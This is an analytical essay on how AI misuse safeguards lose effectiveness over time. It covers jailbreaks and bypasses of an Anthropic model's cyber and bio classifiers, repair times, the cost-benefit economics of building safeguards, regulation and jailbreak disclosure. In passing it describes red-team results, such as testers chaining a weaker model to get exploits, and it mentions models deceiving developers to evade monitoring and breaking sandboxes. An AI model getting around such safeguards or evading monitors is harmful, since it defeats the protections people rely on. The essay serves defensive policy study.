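The first row of the table is evidence that the safeguards became more accurate. Anthropic never meant to block secure coding, and it found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of it. The third row shows a change in what Anthropic meant to block. In July, it still aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. For Fable 5.1, it allowed searches for flaws in source code at every level of access and mentioned no exception for flaws that are hard to find. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users, because attackers often have no access to the source code while defenders usually do.

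So in September anyone could do much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do in June. Anthropic's policy now permits the model to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but not a working exploit. At least part of what a similar report described would count as normal use today.

Anthropic had a good reason to stop blocking searches for flaws in source code. On one of its tests, the model behind Fable 5.1, run without safeguards, found flaws in 78.7% of attempts, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which already let ordinary users run such searches. Blocking them in Fable 5.1 would have denied attackers little that they couldn't get from Opus 5. The gap was large for writing exploits. On an old version of the Firefox browser, the model behind Fable 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98.0% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Anthropic kept the safeguard where its model offered the most extra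 help. However, the first test counts any crash as a success, so it can't show whether Fable 5.1 finds serious flaws that Opus 5 would miss.

The remaining safeguards held up fairly well in tests. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker allowed 400 calls to the model. Testers from the company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete exploit from it alone. They produced a working exploit in four sessions, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help. Still, an attacker can find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and then use a model with poorer safeguards to exploit it.

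Anthropic also relaxed the 30-day data retention rule it had introduced at launch. From September, eligible business customers could use the model with no data retention until the release of a new system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic may have other ways to monitor this traffic, but during that period it has less data for reconstructing an attack.

Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that addressing such concerns could become the standard approach to releases. Anthropic loosened the safeguards further in November with Fable 5.2, which blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).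 Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. They may be, but a developer will hear more about false positives than about missed attacks, because harmless users complain when they are blocked and successful attackers have no reason to report themselves.

### Why a universal jailbreak would be harder to repair

Anthropic repaired a break that exposed one kind of behaviour, which it could describe and train a classifier to recognise. A universal jailbreak would open many kinds of dangerous work at once. Blocking them one by one might take too long, so the developer might have to change how the classifiers work. Anthropic's redesign around an exchange classifier came out about a year after the original design, so eighteen days is a poor estimate of how long such a repair would take. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

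The biology launch suggests a stopgap in which a developer could block almost the whole affected field, send those requests to a weaker model, and narrow the block over the following weeks as it retrains the classifier. Defenders would temporarily lose the best model for their work, but everyone else could keep using it for other things. The export-control order ruled out this compromise because it covered the whole model.

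A stopgap works only once the developer knows about the jailbreak. Amazon reported its bypass two days after the launch, but a criminal group would have reason to keep one secret. Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks, and plans to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Neither helps much if only attackers know about a jailbreak. If they had used one for three months before anyone noticed, an 18-day repair would give them about 108 days of access in total. Halving the repair time would cut that by only nine days, so faster detection would help much more in that case.

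## A worked calculation for deciding whether to build

A developer deciding whether to build a safeguard has to weigh how much harm it will prevent, how quickly it will become less effective, what upkeep will cost and when attackers will be able to get the same help elsewhere. A short calculation can combine these inputs and show which matter most, but nobody knows them well enough for it to give a trustworthy figure for any real safeguard.

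### The basic model

The first case is a fixed safeguard. Let C be the cost of building it, and let B be the harm it prevents in its first month, measured in the same unit as C. B excludes harm that attackers could do just as easily with another model. C should include the value of what the same people and materials could otherwise have produced. For example, the Westwall's cost included the housing that Germany left unbuilt.

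The monthly benefit then falls at a rate d. After t months the safeguard prevents B × e^(−dt) a month, where e is about 2.718. The protection window closes after H months, and the safeguard prevents nothing from then on. Adding up the harm prevented over the window and subtracting the building cost gives the net value V:

V = (B/d)(1 − e^(−dH)) − C

If the window never closes, this simplifies to B/d − C. The half-life, the time it takes the monthly benefit to halve, is easier to think about than d and equals about 0.69/d months.

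The table uses invented numbers, with C = 6 and B = 1. The last two rows add upkeep of 0.3 a month, which keeps the safeguard at full value.

| Safeguard | Window | Harm prevented | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, half-life 3 months | No end | 4.33 | 6 | −1.67 |
| Fixed, half-life 6 months | No end | 8.66 | 6 | 2.66 |
| Fixed, half-life 6 months | 12 months | 6.49 | 6 | 0.49 |
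| Fixed, half-life 6 months | 6 months | 4.33 | 6 | −1.67 |
| Maintained | 12 months | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Maintained | 6 months | 6 | 7.8 | −1.8 |

If the window never closes, a fixed safeguard is worth building when its half-life is longer than about 4.2 months. But if the window lasts only six months, the longer-lived safeguard produces a loss instead of a gain. It is worth building only if the window lasts at least 10.2 months, which is longer than most current estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

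A safeguard may also work perfectly until someone breaks it completely. In that case d is roughly the monthly chance of a break, which is about 11% for a half-life of six months. The formula then gives the average result, which is the same as for gradual decline, but the outcomes vary much more. Half of the safeguards with this half-life break within six months, before they have recovered their cost, even though building them was worthwhile on average if the window stays open. An early break is therefore weak evidence that the developer should not have built the safeguard.

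The length of the window is uncertain too. Suppose an equally capable free model has the same chance, h, of appearing in any month. The expected net value is then B/(d + h) − C. With a half-life of six months and an average window of 12 months, the safeguard prevents 5.03 units of harm, compared with 6.49 if the window lasts exactly 12 months, so the small gain becomes a loss of about 1. Uncertainty lowers the expected value because an unusually short window removes months when the safeguard works best, while an unusually long one only adds months after it has mostly decayed.

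Real values of B and d are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. No published test seems to measure d directly. A developer can still try a range of values and see whether the decision changes.

### Upkeep and repairs

If m is the monthly cost of upkeep, a safeguard kept at full value is worth (B − m)H − C. Upkeep looks clearly worthwhile over 12 months, since it costs 3.6 and prevents 5.5 units of harm that a fixed safeguard with a half-life of six months would let through. Over six months it costs 1.8 and prevents only 1.7, because a new safeguard hasn't lost much value yet.

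For the same reason, a developer who knew when the window would close should stop upkeep shortly before then. With a 12-month window, stopping about three months early would raise the gain from 2.4 to 2.8. In practice, the developer won't know the date, and stopping too soon could greatly reduce the gain.

Assuming that upkeep maintains the safeguard's full value is optimistic, because attackers get through between a break and its repair. Suppose upkeep prevents gradual decline, but complete breaks still happen about once for every 8.7 months the safeguard is working. If the developer needs 18 days to close each break, roughly as long as Anthropic took with Fable 5 in June, the gain over 12 months falls from 2.4 to about 1.7. If each break also goes unnoticed for three months, the gain becomes a loss of about 0.4.

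### False positives, reuse and time for defenders

Let F be the monthly value of the harmless work that a safeguard blocks. A fixed safeguard prevents less harm as it ages, but F usually doesn't shrink. The safeguard blocks a nurse's harmless question whether or not attackers have found a way around it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) warns of the same pattern in academic publishing, where skilled participants may adapt to a control while it continues to burden ordinary users.

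The developer should switch a fixed safeguard off when its monthly benefit falls below F, which happens after ln(B/F)/d months. With F = 0.2 and a half-life of six months, the safeguard's useful life is about 14 months. Even if the developer switches it off then, the gain of 2.66 in the table becomes a loss of 1.86. An F of only about 0.09 is enough to cancel the gain, which helps to explain why developers put so much work into reducing false positives.

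Reusable parts, by contrast, strengthen the case for building. If half of the building cost goes to rules, training data and testing tools that the next model will also need, only 3 of the 6 units should be counted against the present safeguard. The safeguard with a six-month half-life and a six-month window then gains 1.33 units instead of losing 1.67. Some parts, such as activation probes, don't carry over to the next model. Reuse also counts as a saving only if the developer would otherwise have paid for the same work later.

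The calculation so far leaves out the benefit of what defenders do with the time. Let G be the later harm they can prevent by finishing their preparations before attackers get the capability. G must exclude any harm already counted in B, or the same attack would count twice.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish first. If they finish at an average rate μ, attackers find a substitute at an average rate λ, and the developer releases the model publicly after a time τ, the chance is

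μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the window lasts a year. The defenders finish first 11% of the time. Keeping the model private forever would barely raise that chance, which can't exceed one in nine. The defenders' speed relative to the attackers' matters more than the length of the window, so even a long window can be nearly useless.

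The same reasoning applies to the invented safeguard. Suppose free substitutes take six months on average to appear, the safeguard's half-life before a complete break is also six months, and G = 5. If defenders need three months on average, they finish before either event about 54% of the time. That adds 2.7 to the 3.5 units of harm that the safeguard prevents directly, for a net gain of about 0.25. If they need a year on average, they finish first 23% of the time, for a net loss of 1.3. Paying for faster repairs can therefore make the safeguard a better investment.

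Delay can also hurt the defenders it is meant to help. Commey shows that restricting a model gives skilled adversaries a head start whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. This applies more to withholding a whole model than to blocking a few dangerous requests, but a safeguard that keeps defenders from using the best tools reduces G and could make it negative. Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release everything, since open access also enables casual misuse and nobody can recall released copies.

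Models like these can produce very different recommendations depending on their inputs. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access came out best in about 8% of them when the inputs had narrow ranges and in about 32% when the ranges were wide. The choice of ranges therefore partly determines the answer, as does the choice of the invented numbers used here.

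### Rare but very large harms

For biological weapons, most of B may come from an attack that will probably never happen. Suppose that, besides the ordinary harm of 1 unit a month, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of an attack that would do 20,000 units of harm, and that the safeguard would stop this attack while it works. The attack adds an average of 2 units a month to B. A safeguard with a half-life of three months and a window of only six months then gains 3.7 units, whereas it would lose 2.8 if the calculation left out the attack.

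If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the same safeguard loses 2.1. The developer can't learn from experience which figure is right, because in either case it would almost certainly see no such attack in six months. It may be more useful to calculate how likely the attack would have to be for the safeguard to break even, which with these numbers is about 1 in 24,000 a month. Experts may find it easier to say whether the risk is above or below that level than to estimate it from scratch.

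A certain loss of 2 units also has the same average as a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 20,000. Most people would give up more to avoid the second if it meant an attack that caused mass death, and that seems right, particularly when nobody can undo the harm, but there is no agreed figure for how much more. A developer can set a limit on the acceptable chance of such an attack, then look for the cheapest way to stay below it.

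### How much should a firm spend?

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) studied a similar decision in ordinary computer security, asking how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let L be the firm's loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, and v the chance that an attack succeeds without extra security. Spending z lowers that chance to S. The firm chooses z to maximize (v − S) × L − z.

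Suppose L is $400,000, every attack would succeed without extra security, and S = 1/(1 + z/100,000). The firm should spend $100,000, a quarter of the loss it would otherwise expect, which leaves a 50% chance that an attack succeeds. Spending another $100,000 would reduce that chance only to a third, saving about $67,000.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of such curves, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In one of the families, protecting very vulnerable information isn't worthwhile, because a firm has to spend a great deal before the chance of a breach falls much.

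*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the limit to controls on AI agents and describes a programme that spends more than the limit as over-insuring. It also warns against wasting money on elaborate reviews of low-stakes actions, which is good advice regardless of the limit. But Gordon and Loeb's proof depends on conditions that many AI safeguards don't meet.

The Gordon-Loeb model covers a single period, so safeguards don't age in it. It assumes that the firm cares only about average losses and that each extra dollar buys a little more security, with no fixed cost to start. But a large part of an AI safeguard's cost is fixed, since a half-built classifier doesn't stop half the attacks. The maintained safeguard in the table costs 9.6 over 12 months. If it prevented all the expected harm, the developer would spend 80% of the value of that harm and still gain 2.4. Gordon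 and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs raise the share worth spending.

The limit also counts only the firm's own losses, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack are mostly outsiders. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) cites later work that includes outsiders' losses. Once outsiders' losses reach 172% of the firm's own expected loss, the maximum worth spending rises to the firm's entire expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, so their 37% limit was not meant to cap spending on safeguards against biological weapons.

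Krutilla and colleagues add ageing to the model. If defences lose value at a yearly rate δ and the yearly return on money is r, a firm should hold working defences worth at most about 0.37/(r + δ) times its expected yearly loss. For defences that last many years, with r + δ = 0.13, the maximum is 2.84 times the expected yearly loss. A half-life of six months means a δ of about 1.39, which is well beyond the range they consider. If their formula still holds there, the maximum with r = 0.05 falls to about 0.26 times the expected yearly loss.

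The maximum yearly cost of holding the defences, including both ageing and the return on the money, stays at 37% of the yearly loss. If the defences age faster, the same yearly budget supports much less protection. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) adds to the same model the possibility of a big change in technology, which may also give firms reason to spend less if they expect it. The closing of the protection window has a similar effect on an AI developer.

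### Waiting to see where attacks come

A developer could build less at first and strengthen whatever attackers break. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010), a summary of their 2009 model, makes a case for this. In the model, a defender faces 25 possible kinds of attack and knows what each defence costs, but is unsure which attacks are cheapest to carry out. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable, and the defender can then block it.

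When British banks introduced cards with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell as expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and online payments faster than the banks had predicted. Many banks then added protection for online payments.

The table gives the model's results for a defender who must build everything at the start and for one who can add defences later. An uncertainty of 0 means the defender knows exactly how hard each attack is.

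| Uncertainty about attacks | Defences built, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Defences built at first, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, waiting leads to more attacks but wastes less money, and the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%. At high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to build does nothing, while one who can respond later still builds something. This suggests that a developer who can update a safeguard has more reason to start than one who can't. But when defences have large upfront costs, Böhme and Moore find that moderate uncertainty is a reason to build more of them at the start.

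Böhme and Moore's defender can afford to learn from attacks because each one costs $25,000 and the protected asset is worth $1 million. Suffering an attack in one round out of six may be tolerable for card fraud, but it would be unacceptable as a way to learn which questions about pathogens a filter should block. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's private costs, and say that public policy may have to correct for harm to others.

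*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves a more general result for a defender who has a fixed budget to spread over many weak points. After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget towards the points the attacker used, weighing all past attacks to avoid overreacting to the latest. Over time, the attacker's average profit becomes almost as low as it would be against the best fixed defence chosen with full knowledge of the system. This holds even if the attacker knows the defender's whole strategy. Learning can also do better than planning when one of many similar targets is far more valuable to attackers than the others. A planner who doesn't know which one it is has to spread the budget thinly, but a learner soon finds out.

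"Over time" can mean many attacks, though. For a system with 100 weak points, all equally hard to defend, the bound on the attacker's extra average profit is about 5% of the defence budget after 1,000 attacks and 21% after 100. After 10 attacks the bound is larger than the whole budget, so it gives no useful guarantee.

Barth and colleagues require that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move the budget freely. The defender must also see the attacks. Many attempts at fraud or ordinary hacking may meet these conditions if the company monitors its traffic well and can retrain its classifiers quickly. The developer of an open-weight model can't move its defences after release and may never see an attack. Barth and colleagues say that a reactive defence is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round" in which the defender can use what it has learned.

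*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies a related model to AI. The defender chooses how much to spend on finding flaws before attackers do and how much on repairing them after a break. Fast repair also discourages attackers, because it leaves them less time to profit. A rational attacker stops trying once the rate at which the defender finds flaws, multiplied by the rate at which it repairs breaks, reaches a certain threshold. If the product is a quarter of that threshold, attackers still get in first half the time. Doubling both rates then quadruples the product and reaches the threshold. The threshold is higher when attackers gain more from each day of access, and lower when searching for flaws costs them more.

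The defender can reasonably spend on prevention, repair, or both, or on neither if the existing defences are good enough or improvements cost too much. The model assumes that harm grows with the time a break stays open, but someone who gets instructions for making a weapon on the first day still has them after the developer closes the gap on the second. Repair only prevents the harm from being repeated, as Majumdar and Chavan recognise. For that kind of attack, money spent on repair can't replace money spent on prevention.

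### When to build, and when to spend elsewhere

A safeguard with a short useful life is worth building if it repays its cost in that time. For a maintained safeguard, the payback time is C/(B − m − F). With C = 6, B = 1, m = 0.3 and F = 0.1, this is 10 months, which is too long for a window of four to eight months. If the safeguard prevents three times as much harm, the payback time falls to about 2.3 months. Developers should measure the time available from when the safeguard starts working, since every month they spend building it after the model's release shortens the window. A crude safeguard that is ready at launch can therefore be better than a precise one that arrives three months later, provided the developer soon reduces its false positives.

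The case for building early is strongest when one successful attack could do irreversible harm. The arguments for waiting depend on the defender surviving the first attacks and learning from them, which may not happen in biology. In that case, a developer may reasonably build a safeguard that would cost more than it saved if it prevented only ordinary misuse. The model must still add something important to what attackers could do without it, and the safeguard must have a fair chance of stopping them.

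A safeguard that seems too short-lived on its own is also worth building if its parts can be reused or if defenders can finish their work in time. Even a safeguard that skilled users can remove at once may be worth having. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards from open-weight models, but the safeguards are still worthwhile if they deter enough casual misuse to outweigh the trouble they cause legitimate users. That benefit would shrink if someone published a version of the model with the safeguards already removed.

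Where attacks are frequent, visible and fairly harmless, it makes more sense to start with modest safeguards and spend more on monitoring and quick repairs. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that use AI. In its model, a firm should spend nothing on AI-specific defence until the system's capability multiplied by the size of the possible loss passes a threshold. Above that threshold, the best amount to spend rises with both capability and possible loss. The model covers a firm's own decision, so a developer whose product could harm many other people should start spending sooner.

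A developer should generally put the money elsewhere if attackers can already get the same help from a free model, or if the window will close before the payback time and defenders have no realistic plan for using the delay. A safeguard that nobody will maintain needs either a long half-life or a very large early benefit. A safeguard may cause more harm than it prevents if most of its false positives affect the people who repair software or develop vaccines.

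A positive net value isn't enough to justify building the safeguard either, because money and skilled staff are limited. Suppose a developer has 6 units to spend and can either build the fixed safeguard, which would prevent 8.66 units of harm, or pay people to write and test patches, which would prevent 10. Both would be worth more than they cost, but the patches should come first because they prevent more harm and because a repaired flaw usually stays repaired after the protection window closes.

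## How laws and standards treat safeguards that age

A law could require AI developers to install a particular safeguard, such as a classifier that reads every answer. It could instead require a result, such as users being unable to get usable weapons advice, or upkeep, such as a new test every six months. A law that requires a particular safeguard is the most likely to become outdated. The main European and American laws avoid that approach and mostly require developers to write a plan for managing dangerous models, follow it and keep it current.

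### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that don't sign it must meet them another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code about dangerous models.

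The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as jailbreaking, given how the company releases the model. It lists examples, including filters on training data, classifiers and staged access, but prescribes none of them. It also sets no minimum cost of breaking a safeguard or number of testing hours, so each company has to decide what is sufficient.

The Code requires a company's overall plan for managing risk, which it calls a framework, to be at least "state-of-the-art". It defines this as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most companies already do well. This standard rises over time, so a plan that met it in 2025 could fall short in 2027 if left unchanged.

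The Code also requires a company to review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. One such reason is that safeguards have become, or will probably become, materially less effective. The company must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a company might write that its explanation depends on nobody having published a universal jailbreak. If someone then publishes one, the company must update the report.

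For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months, but it can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, the tools and settings it works with) haven't changed. This exception doesn't seem to account for the fact that a safeguard around an unchanged model can get weaker as attackers learn. The company must still monitor the model and update the report if it has grounds to doubt its earlier reasoning, but it may not find those grounds unless someone attacks the safeguard again with current methods.

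Outside testers could do that. The Code requires companies to give an adequate number of them free access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not retaliate against testers who follow its rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and uses outsiders to check that the safeguards work. It must then follow the framework, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

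SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding but leaves most of their content to the company. The company must review the framework that contains these promises at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can apparently weaken its promises as long as it does so openly.

California had considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have made developers strictly liable for some harms and given them 72 hours to report an incident, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York has now adopted the 72-hour deadline in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.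 The two states' laws are otherwise similar, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports they require as identical.

| Rule | Outside testing | Regular review | First report of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Free access for selected testers | Framework yearly; reports on top models every six months, with exceptions | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
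| California SB 53 | Developer describes its own approach | Framework yearly | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

A jailbreak alone usually doesn't count as an incident, so it usually doesn't trigger these deadlines. SB 53 covers four kinds of event. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control of a model, but only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

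A developer may therefore have to report a model that evades its monitor even if no one has been hurt, but not a user who gets past a classifier. SB 53 doesn't seem to require a developer to tell the state if a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for biology. New York's definition includes the same wording about deceptive models, as excerpted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's deadlines also depend on harm. A serious jailbreak could give a company reason to update its report on the model, but the company would only have to finish the update in "a reasonable amount of time".

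SB 53 also doesn't let safeguards lapse when the protection window closes. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from sources other than general AI models. A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion by pointing to a free model that gives the same dangerous help. This rule may keep companies paying for safeguards that no longer prevent much. But if other models did count, the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone. The EU Code's only exception is that developers no longer have to protect a model against theft once a more capable one is free to download.

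Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, though both considered them. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York legislators removed a similar requirement before the bill passed. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

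Audits make it harder for a company to ignore its own promises, but they may reveal little about whether its safeguards work. The audits in the California draft would have checked only whether developers followed their own protocols. A company that promised little could pass easily, and so could a company with an excellent protocol whose classifier attackers had learned to evade. A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and changed its safeguards substantially in July, August, September and November.

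### Federal testing and three bills

The US has no federal law of this kind. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the framework works as a licensing system in practice, especially after the export-control order on Fable 5. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires developers to use particular safeguards, achieve particular results or maintain their safeguards.

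Anthropic has promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and its safeguards, so that they can attack both before release. It has also promised to share the new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak. The second promise does more to address ageing, because a test before release examines a safeguard when it is newest.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably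 see a safeguard weaken as it happened. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice as long as most current protection windows.

### A standard with a version number

FAR.AI proposes a standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, that changes as attacks do. Version 1.0 covers hacking and weapons that could cause mass casualties. It lists common jailbreak techniques and ways to combine them, and requires safeguards that prevent any of these attacks from reliably getting usable help from the model. Timm and colleagues separately recommend ways to meet the standard, such as monitoring the model's reasoning and activations and adding independent filters, but developers can use other methods.

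The standard requires a result, but a much more definite one than "sufficiently robust", because anyone with the right tools can run the attacks and count the successes. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attack and defence techniques advance, and the version number shows which version a company has passed.

Version 1.0 sets a deliberately low bar. It leaves out attacks that adapt to the target and covers no other kinds of misuse. Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't guarantee security, but that a system that fails lacks defences already in use elsewhere. Companies could also train their safeguards on the listed techniques without getting better at stopping new ones. In Young's tests, guardrails did far better on public prompts than on new ones, which suggests this is a real danger.

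A government that wants to use the standard has to choose which version to cite. A law that required Version 1.0 would be outdated once attackers changed their methods, but one that required the latest version would let a private nonprofit change companies' legal duties. One solution is for a regulator to review each new version and give companies a few months to meet it.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

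When Amazon reported its bypass of Fable 5 in June, the company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious it was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
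- how easily someone could find or obtain it

Anthropic says the first two describe what an attacker gets, and the other two how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.

A jailbreak's scores can change even if the jailbreak itself stays the same. For example, a universal jailbreak that takes an expert days to use would score high on the first two criteria and low on the others. If someone then publishes a program that automates the work, the last two scores jump. Once a free model has the same abilities, the first score falls, and the jailbreak hardly matters even if nobody has fixed it. Developers should therefore rescore a jailbreak whenever it becomes easier to use or the abilities it unlocks become available elsewhere.

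The scale is less definite about what a developer must do. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, but its example of that class is a jailbreak already being used to cause devastating harm to power grids or banks. Its June announcement gave no repair deadlines for less severe jailbreaks. The developer also assigns the score and has an obvious interest in keeping it low. Even so, with a shared scale, officials in June could have argued about something more specific than whether the model was dangerous.

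### Somewhere to report it

A severity scale is of little use if the developer never hears about the jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google relied on feedback buttons and a legal form in its products. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the company behind Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

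The existing routes for reporting jailbreaks have their own problems. To report jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons of mass destruction, researchers had to be accepted into an OpenAI or Anthropic programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Researchers may also be unsure whether they can warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a finding without such an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing, and tell other affected companies.

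Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown rather than the severity of the risks. That may be part of the reason, but the details of a biology jailbreak can also be more dangerous to publish. This danger would justify keeping prompts and answers secret for a long time, but not hiding the jailbreak's existence from governments.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to narrow their confidentiality agreements, publish how they grade findings, accept reports all year, and share data with each other. Later, an independent clearinghouse would take reports, grade them by a common standard, and alert every affected company and the relevant authorities at once. Researchers would stay silent for a limited time while companies made repairs, then publish their work and receive credit and payment. Ordinary software has had a similar system since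 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing reports of flaws to the companies that could fix them. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the same centre.

Google objects that jailbreaks take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 supports their reply for narrow jailbreaks, but a universal jailbreak might take much longer to fix than the period of silence lasts, and downloaded copies of an open-weight model would stay unrepaired. A clearinghouse would also be an attractive target for thieves because it would hold working attacks on many models.

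It would still be worth having if it could keep those attacks secure. The proposal calls for publishing how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long repairs take, and developers need both figures to estimate how quickly a safeguard loses value. State incident channels don't fill this gap. New York's will accept reports from any member of the public, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), but only about critical safety incidents. The EU Code protects testers from retaliation when a company has given them access, so someone who finds a jailbreak uninvited may not be covered.

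### What cryptography does differently

Cryptographers also expect their protections to age, and plan to replace them before they fail. NIST sets dates for retiring encryption methods. Its draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024) would make the common 2048-bit version of RSA, a method for encrypting and signing data, "deprecated" after 2030 and "disallowed" after 2035. Organisations could keep using it while it was deprecated if they accepted some risk, but would then have to stop. NIST proposed these dates because a large quantum computer could break the method, although nobody had built one.

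New evidence can make such deadlines look too late. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptographic algorithms now in use. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected, but both moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. They could switch because NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, well before anyone urgently needed them.

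AI developers could copy some of this. They could announce a safeguard's next review date at launch, build their systems so that one part can be replaced without redesigning the rest, and start work on a successor while the current version still works. They could also act on early signs of weakness, as the two companies did, instead of waiting for an attack.

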